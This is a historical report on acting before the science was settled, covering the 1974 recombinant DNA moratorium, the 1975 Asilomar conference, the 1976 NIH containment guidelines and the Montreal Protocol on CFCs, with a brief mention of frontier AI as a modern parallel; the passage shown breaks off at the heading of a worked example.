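# Precaution before the science was settled: Asilomar, the Montreal Protocol and frontier AI

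## What does it mean to restrict something before the science is settled?

In July 1974 eleven biologists, writing as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, made in the laboratory by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Nobody had shown that the experiments were dangerous. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) said the concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safety rules.

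In September 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required each country that joined to hold its consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries that used little could take ten years longer. The evidence was a 1974 theory that CFCs would thin the ozone layer and an unexpected loss of ozone over Antarctica, which scientists had reported in 1985 but not yet fully explained.

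Both decisions are examples of precaution, which here means restricting an activity because it may cause serious harm, before anyone has shown that it does.

### The two technologies

DNA is the molecule that carries the hereditary instructions of living things. By the early 1970s, biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular places and leave ends that stick to other fragments with matching ends. They could now join, for example, a piece of frog DNA to bacterial DNA. A loose fragment does not multiply by itself, so researchers insert it into a plasmid, a small, self-copying ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome. They then put the plasmid into a living bacterium, the host. As the host grows and divides, it copies the plasmid, including the foreign fragment, until a flask holds enormous numbers of copies.

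Part of the worry came from the usual host, *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The committee reasoned that new DNA placed in *E. coli* might therefore spread among people, animals, plants or other bacteria, with unpredictable effects. *Trust in Science*, a later paper about the ban on editing the human germline, lists the sequences that caused most concern: genes for antibiotic resistance, genes for bacterial toxins, and DNA from viruses that can cause cancer.

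CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are very stable, which made them useful as propellants, coolants and solvents and for making foams. Their stability also lets them drift unaltered into the stratosphere, a high region of the atmosphere that contains most of the world's ozone. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Morris, in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, lists the harm this radiation does when it reaches the ground, including skin cancer, cataracts, weakened immune systems and crop damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone.

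Recombinant DNA was a research method that had no practical application yet, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) pointed out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. A halt delayed scientists' work and perhaps prevented some discoveries. CFCs, by contrast, were an established product with factories and customers, so cutting them meant changing things that people already made and bought.

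### Why the two cases look unusual

People may fail to prevent a harm because nobody yet knew of the hazard or how to prevent it (a knowledge gap), or because they did not use a safety measure they already knew (an adoption failure). The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of hazards between 1896 and 2000, contains many examples of both. In some cases regulators did nothing and nobody could have foreseen the harm that followed. In others they ignored warnings that the agency describes as "loud and late".

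CFCs before 1974 belong with the knowledge gaps. The agency classes the damage to the ozone layer as a surprise, since nobody had thought to look for it. Asbestos began as a knowledge gap and became an adoption failure. The agency puts the cancer mesothelioma among the unknown effects of asbestos before 1959, and it counts both the diseases and their probabilities as known from 1965. More research, the obvious answer to a knowledge gap, would have done little for workers who kept breathing the dust after that.

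Precaution is an attempt to act while a knowledge gap is still partly open, and it runs against the usual expectation, which is that safety measures wait for knowledge. First somebody notices a harm, then somebody traces the cause, and the rule comes last. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes this as the regulatory practice of the past. Regulators often disregarded a possible harm because they had no scientific proof of its cause, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met in the United States in 1998 had a similar complaint. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave the victims to prove what injured them. (SEHN is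 the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting.)

Asilomar and Montreal are offered as counterexamples because the restriction seems to have come first in both cases. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the 1974 halt the first voluntary moratorium (an agreed temporary halt to a named activity) in the history of science, and adds that scientists everywhere observed it. Morris claims that the Montreal Protocol began the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals "long before the science was certain". He says openly that he is collecting documents for people who argue for fast action under uncertainty, so his claim needs checking against what scientists knew in 1987. The same dispute over how much proof a restriction requires has now reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose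 AI models at a given time.

### Existence, size and remedy

"Before the science was settled" can mean before people knew whether a hazard existed, how likely and how bad the harm would be, or what would prevent it. One of these questions may be settled while another is still open, so it helps to ask which were open in each case.

In 1974 the biologists could not say whether their hazard existed or how large it was. They had a plausible account of how it might arise but very few data. A year later, Berg and colleagues still expected estimates of the risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first". The biologists knew rather more about prevention. A laboratory that never makes an organism cannot release it, so a halt works whatever the hazard turns out to be. Laboratories also had air locks, filters and safety cabinets for handling highly infectious microbes. The Asilomar participants wanted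 to rely on weakened bacteria as well, which should die outside the laboratory. This additional barrier was doubtful, and they admitted that they knew little about how well even ordinary laboratory strains survive outside.

In the preamble to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments treated the existence of the hazard as accepted, recognising that emissions of certain substances "can significantly deplete" the ozone layer. A preamble is a diplomatic text and does not prove that scientists agreed, but the biologists' letter contains no comparable statement. The size of the hazard was less certain. The obvious remedy was to emit less, but by Morris's account scientists were still asking in late 1988 how many chemicals governments would have to control, and how fast and how deep the cuts would have to be.

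The European Environment Agency divides up the unknown slightly differently. It speaks of risk when people know both the possible impacts and their probabilities, uncertainty when they know the impacts but not the probabilities, and ignorance when they know neither. Philosophers use nearly the same terms; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines ignorance as not knowing the full set of possible outcomes. On this scheme, the ozone case had moved from ignorance to uncertainty by 1987, because Molina and Rowland had named the harm. Recombinant DNA is harder to place. The biologists could name several harms they feared, but they also thought the new molecules might have properties nobody could fully predict, which is at least partly ignorance. The scheme has no separate category for the question of remedy. The agency also reserves "precaution" for action under ignorance and calls action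 under uncertainty "precautionary prevention", a narrower usage than this report's.

Whether something counts as settled also depends on the standard of proof. The European Environment Agency notes that the standard can range from "reasonable grounds for concern", a phrase of the European Commission, to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. It regards the choice between them as political, since it determines who bears the consequences if the decision turns out to be wrong. Scientists who went to Antarctica in 1986 to look for the cause of the ozone loss concluded that the chemistry of man-made compounds "probably plays an important role". Morris quotes that "probably" as a sign of how uncertain the science still was, but someone who asks only for reasonable grounds could quote the same sentence to show that the matter was settled enough.

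Restricting something before there is proof can also be a serious mistake. The agency accepts that too much precaution loses innovations and lines of research, and the signatories of the 1974 letter conceded that their request would postpone, and possibly end, some worthwhile experiments.

### The precautionary principle

Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol are both older than the texts that people now quote as the precautionary principle, but the idea was already in circulation. Some scholars trace it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, the principle of foresight) of the 1970s. The governments at Montreal used the words "precautionary measures" twice in their preamble, but they also declared there that measures to protect the ozone layer should be based on relevant scientific knowledge.

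The best-known wording of the precautionary approach is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). States are to apply the approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This demand is fairly modest because it rules out only one excuse for inaction. States may still do nothing if the damage is minor or the measure costs too much.

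The participants in the 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters, wanted a stronger principle. In the statement that SEHN published, they said that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They did not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, and they said that those who propose the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Russell Peterson, a former DuPont chemist who chaired the US Council on Environmental Quality, had made the same point about CFCs in the 1970s: "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty" (quoted in Morris).

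These are two of many versions. *Precautions & nature*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, counts at least twenty definitions and finds them incompatible. They range from weak ones that no reasonable person could object to, among which the essay places Rio's, to strong ones that would require governments to rethink regulation altogether.

The two cases fit these wordings unevenly. The Rio text addresses states and concerns the environment, so it would not have covered a group of scientists restraining their own work largely for fear of disease. The Wingspread statement would have, because it names scientists among those who must take precautions. The biologists also came close to the Wingspread burden of proof, because the experiments on their list were to wait until someone had evaluated the hazard better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.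 The Montreal Protocol went less far, since it let companies keep making CFCs in smaller amounts without anyone first having to show that the chemicals were harmless.

### Timeline, 1971 to 1992

Accounts of the recombinant DNA debate often begin with a conference in 1973. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the debate's European side, goes back to a 1971 summer school in Sicily. The biochemist Paul Berg recalled about eighty people there discussing the hazards of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. The halt came three years after that discussion. The first warning about CFCs appeared only weeks before the biologists' letter, but the ozone treaty took another thirteen years. The dates of the treaty's later revisions come from the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*.

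| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 1971 | Berg lectures in Sicily on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus of bacteria | *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* |
| January 1973 | Berg organises a first meeting at Asilomar, on biohazards in research | National Library of Medicine |
| Summer 1973 | Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others have put a plasmid with antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*; scientists ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards | National Library of Medicine |
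| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer | Morris |
| 26 July 1974 | Berg and ten others call for a halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments | *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar conference recommends that most of the work proceed under safeguards | National Library of Medicine |
| July 1976 | The US National Institutes of Health issue guidelines for recombinant DNA research | National Library of Medicine |
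| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, the parent treaty of the Montreal Protocol | *Montreal Protocol* |
| May 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin report the loss of ozone over Antarctica | Morris |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | *Montreal Protocol* |
| Late 1988 | By this time scientists are clear that CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere | Morris |
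| 1 January 1989 | The Montreal Protocol enters into force | *Montreal Protocol* |
| 27–29 June 1990 | The parties revise the Protocol in London | United Nations handbook |
| 3–14 June 1992 | Governments meet in Rio de Janeiro and proclaim the Rio Declaration | Rio Declaration |
| 23–25 November 1992 | The parties revise the Protocol again, in Copenhagen | United Nations handbook |

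## What did biologists know when they stopped some of their own experiments in 1974?

When the biologists' letter appeared in July 1974, some of them had been worried for three years, starting with a single experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus whose DNA forms a small ring. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, describes the plan as it stood in spring 1971. Berg's group would join SV40 DNA to bacterial genes for using the sugar galactose, then put the result into cultured animal cells and also into *E. coli*. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, was curious whether the bacteria would copy the virus's DNA.

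In June 1971 Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Her teacher there, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. He pointed out that SV40 causes tumours in small animals and transforms human cells in culture, making them look like tumour cells. If *E. coli* carrying SV40 DNA got into a laboratory worker's gut, they might multiply there and keep copying the virus's genes. Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition" and said it would be a disaster if one of the agents researchers were handling turned out to cause cancer in people, though he did not claim to know that any of them did.

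*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes Berg as annoyed and somewhat disbelieving. He nevertheless asked other scientists what they thought, and some told him that nobody should cross a certain line in altering genomes until more was known. That autumn he told his group to postpone the *E. coli* step because, according to the National Library of Medicine, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

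The sources disagree about whether Berg originally planned to put the molecules into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine says he had not planned to do so deliberately. Fredrickson treats that step as part of the experiment, and the NIH biochemist Maxine Singer, whom Grace quotes, called it the "next logical step" in 1975. Singer knew Berg and was writing only a few years later, so her version is probably the better one. Berg gave up only part of the project. His group still made the joined molecule in the test tube and published the method in 1972.

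### The evidence on SV40

Researchers first isolated SV40 in 1960 and soon found that it could produce tumours in hamsters. This alarmed the makers of polio vaccine, who grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells. They often found SV40 in those cells, and they also found it in some lots of vaccine. A survey in 1961 and 1962 showed that many vaccinated people had antibodies to SV40. Several million people had received the contaminated vaccine, and this accidental exposure had already provided some evidence about the virus in humans.

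After postponing his experiment, Berg asked Pollack to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists, nearly all of them American, came to Asilomar in January 1973. They reviewed the evidence that known viruses cause cancer in humans and, Fredrickson reports, could not support a single case. The available information on the vaccine recipients did not suggest any change in the rate or type of cancer. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had been among the more worried in the field, recalled that the participants were less concerned afterwards.

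This was the best evidence against Pollack's fear, and it came from people, whereas the tumours were in hamsters. But it was already clear that a fuller epidemiological study would be needed. And the vaccine recipients had been exposed to the ordinary virus, not to gut bacteria that contained its DNA and copied it each time they divided, and nobody knew whether that would make a difference.

Biologists also had good reason to doubt that laboratories would contain a dangerous organism if they made one. Many people entering the field had trained as biochemists and had little experience handling germs. They sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with a plug of cotton between the liquid and their lips. Berg told Grace that experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pour gallons of culture down the drain. Laboratory infections could kill. The NIH building that Berg visited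 in 1971 to ask about SV40 was dedicated to scientists who had died of diseases they caught at work.

People who agreed on these facts could still disagree about what to do. At the 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the experiments and would get none of the credit. Other participants worried that safety equipment would use up research money. Recombinant DNA does not appear in the meeting's published proceedings.

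### An easier method and a public warning

Berg's postponement was effective partly because few others could have done the experiment. The early method needed many enzymes and considerable skill. In spring 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated a new DNA-cutting enzyme, EcoRI. Mertz then discovered that it leaves sticky ends, which made joining DNA much simpler. One laboratory could no longer prevent an experiment by postponing it, because within about a year, Berg told Grace, the work "could literally be a high school science experiment".

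Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used EcoRI to combine two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the product into *E. coli*. Boyer described this in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge in England, Edward Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs, Singer and Dieter Soll of Yale, to put the hazards on the programme. The chairs found time on the last morning. Singer recalled that the participants voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and by a smaller but substantial majority to make the letter public.

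In that letter, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that scientists might create new kinds of viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They called certain hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if these seemed necessary. They reported no illness or accident. The alarm came from the new ability to make hybrid molecules and from what people already knew about tumour viruses and bacteria.

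Ziff took the warning to the wider public in *New Scientist* that October. Dixon (1973) reported in *A DNA danger* that Ziff was careful to call the risks still hypothetical. The body has defences against foreign DNA, but nobody had tested either the dangers or the defences in this setting.

### What the 1974 letter asked for

The Academy asked Berg to lead the response, though its own officials were ambivalent. Paul Marks, who chaired its medical sciences division, wrote that he was as worried about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards. Berg and six colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974, nominally to plan a review of the question. Berg recalled that Norton Zinder, one of the six, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments.

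Since the Gordon Conference, researchers had put resistance genes from *Staphylococcus*, a different kind of bacterium, into *E. coli*, where the genes worked. They had also inserted toad DNA, which the bacteria copied into RNA, the molecule cells make as a step towards producing proteins. Others had fruit fly DNA ready to insert. These results made it harder to assume that foreign genes would be inactive in a new host, but they did not show that recombinant bacteria could make anybody ill.

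The committee treated three kinds of experiment differently, as Fredrickson summarises its letter:

| Experiment | What the committee asked |
|---|---|
| Making new self-copying plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to form toxins, where those strains did not already have it | Defer |
| Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA | Defer |
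| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully before going ahead |

Berg's original experiment was of the second kind. Ordinary animal DNA, such as the toad genes, was left to each scientist's judgement.

Either a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate containment could end the deferral, so containment would be enough even if nobody ever learned whether the molecules were dangerous. Evaluating the hazards was awkward because some of the evidence could only come from experiments. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute, who attended the 1975 conference, later asked how anyone could have determined the reality without experimenting and taking "a minimum of risk". The committee also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

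Berg told Grace four decades later that most of the signatories probably thought the experiments carried "little or no risk", but that none of them could say the risk was zero. The long run of safe experiments since then may have coloured his memory, but his account fits the letter, in which the committee wrote of potential hazards and never said that harm was likely. The committee asked for a delay because of a small chance of harm that it could not estimate.

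Cohen had asked to join the committee, and Berg had reportedly turned him down. When Cohen learned that no plasmid experts had been at the MIT meeting, he feared that the restrictions would fall mainly on his own field and threatened to write a rival letter with Boyer. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter, and eventually invited Boyer and two more colleagues from Stanford as well. Fredrickson takes this story from the journalist John Lear. If this account is right, the committee won over the people best placed to do the deferred experiments, who were also its most likely public opponents.

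### How well did the moratorium hold?

Nobody could be sure that scientists elsewhere would observe the pause, because the committee had no power over them and no precedent to follow. Some biologists rejected any limit on research on principle, and others thought the danger was exaggerated. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a London reference laboratory for gut bacteria, argued in *Nature* that careless use of antibiotics had put more pressure on bacteria than all the world's researchers could. His argument was reasonable for antibiotic resistance, but it did not apply to the experiments with tumour viruses.

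Nearly all later accounts say that everyone complied. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, an essay for the Nobel Prize website, Berg (2004) wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed" despite "widespread consternation". Berg and Singer (1995) had used the same words. Grace also reports universal compliance and adds that nobody enforced the moratorium, but she relies on Berg for the claim that everyone complied. Much of this testimony therefore comes from Berg, who organised the halt. None of these accounts names a breach or describes an inspection that could have found one.

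There are still reasons to believe that biologists observed the halt. The field was small, and its members met often and followed each other's work closely. Scientists also get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, in enough detail for others to check. Anyone who did a deferred experiment would have had to admit to it in print or keep it secret and gain little from it. This would have discouraged cheating and exposed most people who cheated and then published. It would not have revealed a failed experiment, or one that somebody started early and wrote up after the halt ended. It is therefore safer to say that there were no known violations than that everyone complied.

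Molecular biologists did not always keep such promises, either. Before the moratorium, Lewis had been studying hybrids of SV40 with another family of viruses, and he was reluctant to share them unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. The NIH came to require outside researchers who wanted potentially hazardous viruses to sign a memorandum. Fredrickson notes that a number of those who signed did not comply with it.

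In France, the halt was not purely voluntary. In the summer of 1974, the government's research agency used its grant reviews to impose a moratorium along the lines the Americans had proposed. Scientists who relied on its money therefore had a financial reason to comply as well as a moral one.

The terms were also fairly easy to comply with. The committee kept its list of deferred experiments short, partly because it thought other scientists would be more likely to accept a short one. A laboratory could keep using the new method for many other purposes, including work with animal DNA if it judged the risk acceptable. The promised meeting gave scientists a date by which to expect a decision and gave opponents a place to argue for lifting the restrictions. It took place in February 1975, only about seven months after the letter.

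Some people waited much longer. Watson had signed the letter but soon turned against the restrictions. He later recalled being depressed because he could not see when his own experiments would start. He waited a couple of years, because the rules that replaced the moratorium held up some work well after the meeting.

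## How were safety rules for recombinant DNA written without measurements of the risk?

The meeting promised in the 1974 letter ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers had invited people doing or considering recombinant DNA research, experts who might help to assess the hazards, and others whom the session chairmen picked. Many of those about to write the rules would therefore have to work under them. The organisers did not ask governments or agencies to send official representatives.

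David Baltimore of MIT opened the conference. Fredrickson reports that Baltimore told the participants to put the hazards before the benefits, and reminded them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. But several biologists from Science for the People, a watchdog group, argued in an open letter that their colleagues could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had more say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

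### What the organisers left out

The organisers knew that many participants were worried about biological weapons. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that the organisers feared the subject would cause alarm, and ruled out discussing it on the grounds that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. This was a poor reason, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025).

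Human genetic engineering was not on the programme either. The sessions covered gut bacteria and plasmids, animal viruses, the DNA of higher organisms, and ethics and law. *Spineless again*, by the campaign group Biosafety Now, quotes an email in which the historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical applications because the meeting was meant to support voluntary controls under the NIH. A simpler explanation is that the participants barely had time to agree on laboratory safety. Whatever the reason, the narrow agenda made agreement easier. Laboratory rules can reduce accidental escapes, but they do little to stop people who want to cause harm.

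### Three panels and an argument about measurement

The organisers had asked three panels to bring draft recommendations. Richard Novick's panel, on plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), had written a long document that sorted experiments into many classes. Some listeners disliked it. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, worried that it would become fixed in legislation. Ephraim Anderson asked which panel members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience.

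James Watson called for an end to the moratorium without restrictions of this kind. Maxine Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter. Cobb reports that Watson also heckled, saying they could not even measure the risks. He was right, and nobody at Asilomar produced a measurement, but the lack of one was not evidence that the work was safe. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone in the audience believed the work carried absolutely no hazard, even with bacterial DNA alone.

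Aaron Shatkin's panel on animal viruses had not realised that its draft was due, so it wrote one on the Sunday night before the conference. Most of its members thought the work could proceed under existing rules for cancer viruses of moderate risk. Andrew Lewis, the NIH virologist, dissented because he wanted biologists to wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the panel unanimously endorsed both physical containment, which uses equipment and procedures to keep organisms in the laboratory, and biological containment, which uses weakened organisms that should not survive outside it.

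Donald Brown's panel dealt with eukaryotes, organisms such as animals and plants whose cells have a nucleus. Its members imagined three ways eukaryotic DNA in a bacterium might do harm. The bacterium might produce something toxic, it might become more virulent or spread to new environments, or the DNA might get into the cells of a plant or animal. The panel worried most about "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and puts the fragments into bacteria without knowing what each fragment contains.

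Brenner led a session on biological containment, which could let such experiments proceed before their hazards were known. The idea caught on, though it was not entirely new. A group of phage specialists worked late that night and had designed a potentially safer phage on paper by morning.

### The lawyers and the vote

A panel of lawyers spoke on the Wednesday evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how courts might hold them liable for negligence, or even without fault. He also suggested that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. Capron later told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned that if scientists did not take the lead in being careful, "there would be others who would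 step in".

Fredrickson believes that this session made the scientists more determined to agree, and Cobb thinks they accepted rules of their own because they feared harsher federal ones. Their motives were therefore mixed. Wanting to keep control of the field helps explain why people who doubted the hazard voted for the rules, but it does not show that they made the rules too weak.

The organisers spent that night drafting a provisional statement, which the participants saw on Thursday morning. Brenner proposed a test of opinion on one sentence, which said that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that the pause was over. An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. Participants disagreed much more about the details, and one man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his panel's work. Shortly after noon Berg put the whole statement to the vote, and four or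 five people opposed it.

Watson and Lederberg voted against the statement. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), they objected that regulating risks nobody could quantify in advance might bring the police into the laboratory. Stanley Cohen said he could not support a text without seeing its wording. His objection was reasonable, because the organisers redrafted the statement after the conference, partly in response to comments sent in later. Waclaw Szybalski of the University of Wisconsin also voted against it, and Philippe Kourilsky says that he did too.

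### Ranking the experiments and matching the precautions

The final summary statement, published in June 1975, relies on biologists to judge how dangerous an experiment might be, mainly from the source of the DNA, and to place it in one of four ranks. Each rank has its own minimum level of containment. Berg and colleagues defined the levels as follows.

| Level | When it applies | Main precautions |
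|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Biologists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests that it will not cause much more disease, resist treatment or behave very differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
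| Moderate risk | The organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure below that of the surroundings; weakened hosts and carriers |
| High risk | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers and treatment of air and waste; hosts and carriers that have passed rigorous tests |

The statement then assigned experiments to these levels. If two kinds of bacteria already exchange DNA in nature, biologists could combine their DNA at the minimal level. Otherwise, the experiment needed at least the low level. DNA from mammals and birds needed the moderate level and a weakened host, because it was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that can infect people. DNA from cold-blooded animals such as frogs could go into the safest available host at the low level, unless the animal made something dangerous, such as a toxin.

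Ranking experiments requires less knowledge than estimating their risk. A biologist only has to judge which of two experiments is more likely to do harm, and it is reasonable to think that mammalian DNA is more likely than frog DNA to carry a virus that infects humans. But the ranking does not show that either experiment is dangerous, or that moderate precautions are enough for a moderate hazard. The participants could have ranked the experiments correctly and still set every level of precaution much too high or much too low.

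Berg and colleagues dealt with the lack of risk measurements in two ways. They recommended postponing some experiments because no existing laboratory or host seemed safe enough. These were experiments with DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, experiments with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. For all other experiments, they recommended precautions that would be stricter at first and change as knowledge improved. They called the precautions assigned to each type of experiment "interim" and proposed annual workshops and meetings to reassess them. They also asked for research on whether foreign DNA helps or hinders a bacterium's survival in nature, and noted that molecular biologists, who did not usually do such research, would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

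### How the NIH turned the statement into rules

The NIH's new advisory committee met on 28 February 1975, the day after the vote, and proposed the provisional statement as interim rules for research the agency funded. Sixteen months of drafting followed. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes how the committee produced a version in July 1975 and received many critical letters, most of them calling it too lax. A new subcommittee revised it. In December the committee compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item.

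*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the committee's fourteen members as of July 1976. Eight also appear on Fredrickson's list of participants at Asilomar, including Szybalski, who had voted against the statement there. Only one member, a professor of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine.

The NIH also held a public meeting in February 1976, where people disagreed about whether the research posed any special hazard. Some thought nature might keep the DNA of bacteria and higher organisms apart, and that biologists were now crossing that barrier with unpredictable results. Others replied that bacteria in the human gut had been exposed to human DNA throughout evolution, so any dangerous combination would already have appeared. Fredrickson, then the NIH director, wrote in his decision that "we do not know which of the above-stated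 propositions is correct". He let the research proceed under conservative rules.

He released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, before the NIH had finished the environmental assessment that US law normally requires first. He reasoned that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape without rules than with them. The NIH acknowledged that the additional hazards were "speculative and therefore not quantifiable" and that confidence in the rules rested essentially on scientists' judgement. The scientists believed that organisms were very unlikely to escape, and that any that did would probably do no serious harm.

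In many cases the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement. They prohibited six kinds of experiment for the time being:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or from cancer viruses of moderate risk;
- deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment;
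- giving microbes a drug resistance that they are not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a drug less useful against disease;
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make harmful products, unless the advisory committee allowed an exception.

Singer concedes that the best laboratories and weakened hosts might well have been enough to contain some of these organisms. The NIH prohibited the experiments anyway because a containment failure, even if unlikely, could do great harm.

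Each permitted experiment received two grades, one for physical containment and one for biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, which was an isolated building or suite of the kind scientists used for the most dangerous germs. P2 and P3 added increasingly strict equipment and procedures. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. Each experiment needed both kinds so that one could make up for a failure of the other.

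### Weakened bacteria and chi-1776

The EK grades applied to *E. coli* K-12, a strain that scientists had grown in laboratories since the 1920s. The NIH had some evidence about it. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy human gut or multiply much there, but it survives the passage through and might pass a plasmid to other bacteria on the way. The guidelines therefore required plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. Another bacterium could still mobilise such a plasmid, but researchers usually could not detect this in laboratory tests that imitated natural conditions. Ordinary K-12 with a plasmid of this kind counted as EK1.

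EK2 required a host and plasmid that biologists had deliberately weakened. Laboratory tests had to show that the plasmid's genes would survive in no more than one in 100 million bacteria outside special laboratory conditions. If someone spilled a billion of these bacteria, about ten at most should survive with their foreign DNA. EK3 required the same result in further tests on animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

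Biologists could weaken a strain with mutations that make it depend on special nutrients, so that it starves without them. Other mutations make it sensitive to the bile salts in the gut. They could also alter the plasmid so that it fails at body temperature or works only in one host. By January 1977, the NIH had certified the *E. coli* strain chi-1776 as EK2 for use with either of two plasmids, pSC101 and pCR1. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

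Certification mattered because many experiments needed EK2. For shotgun experiments with *E. coli*, Singer gives these requirements:

| Source of the DNA | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4 | EK2 |
| Primates (alternative) | P3 | EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange DNA with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

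Since no EK3 system existed, a biologist who wanted to clone adult primate DNA this way needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

### A worked example: a gene from a chicken

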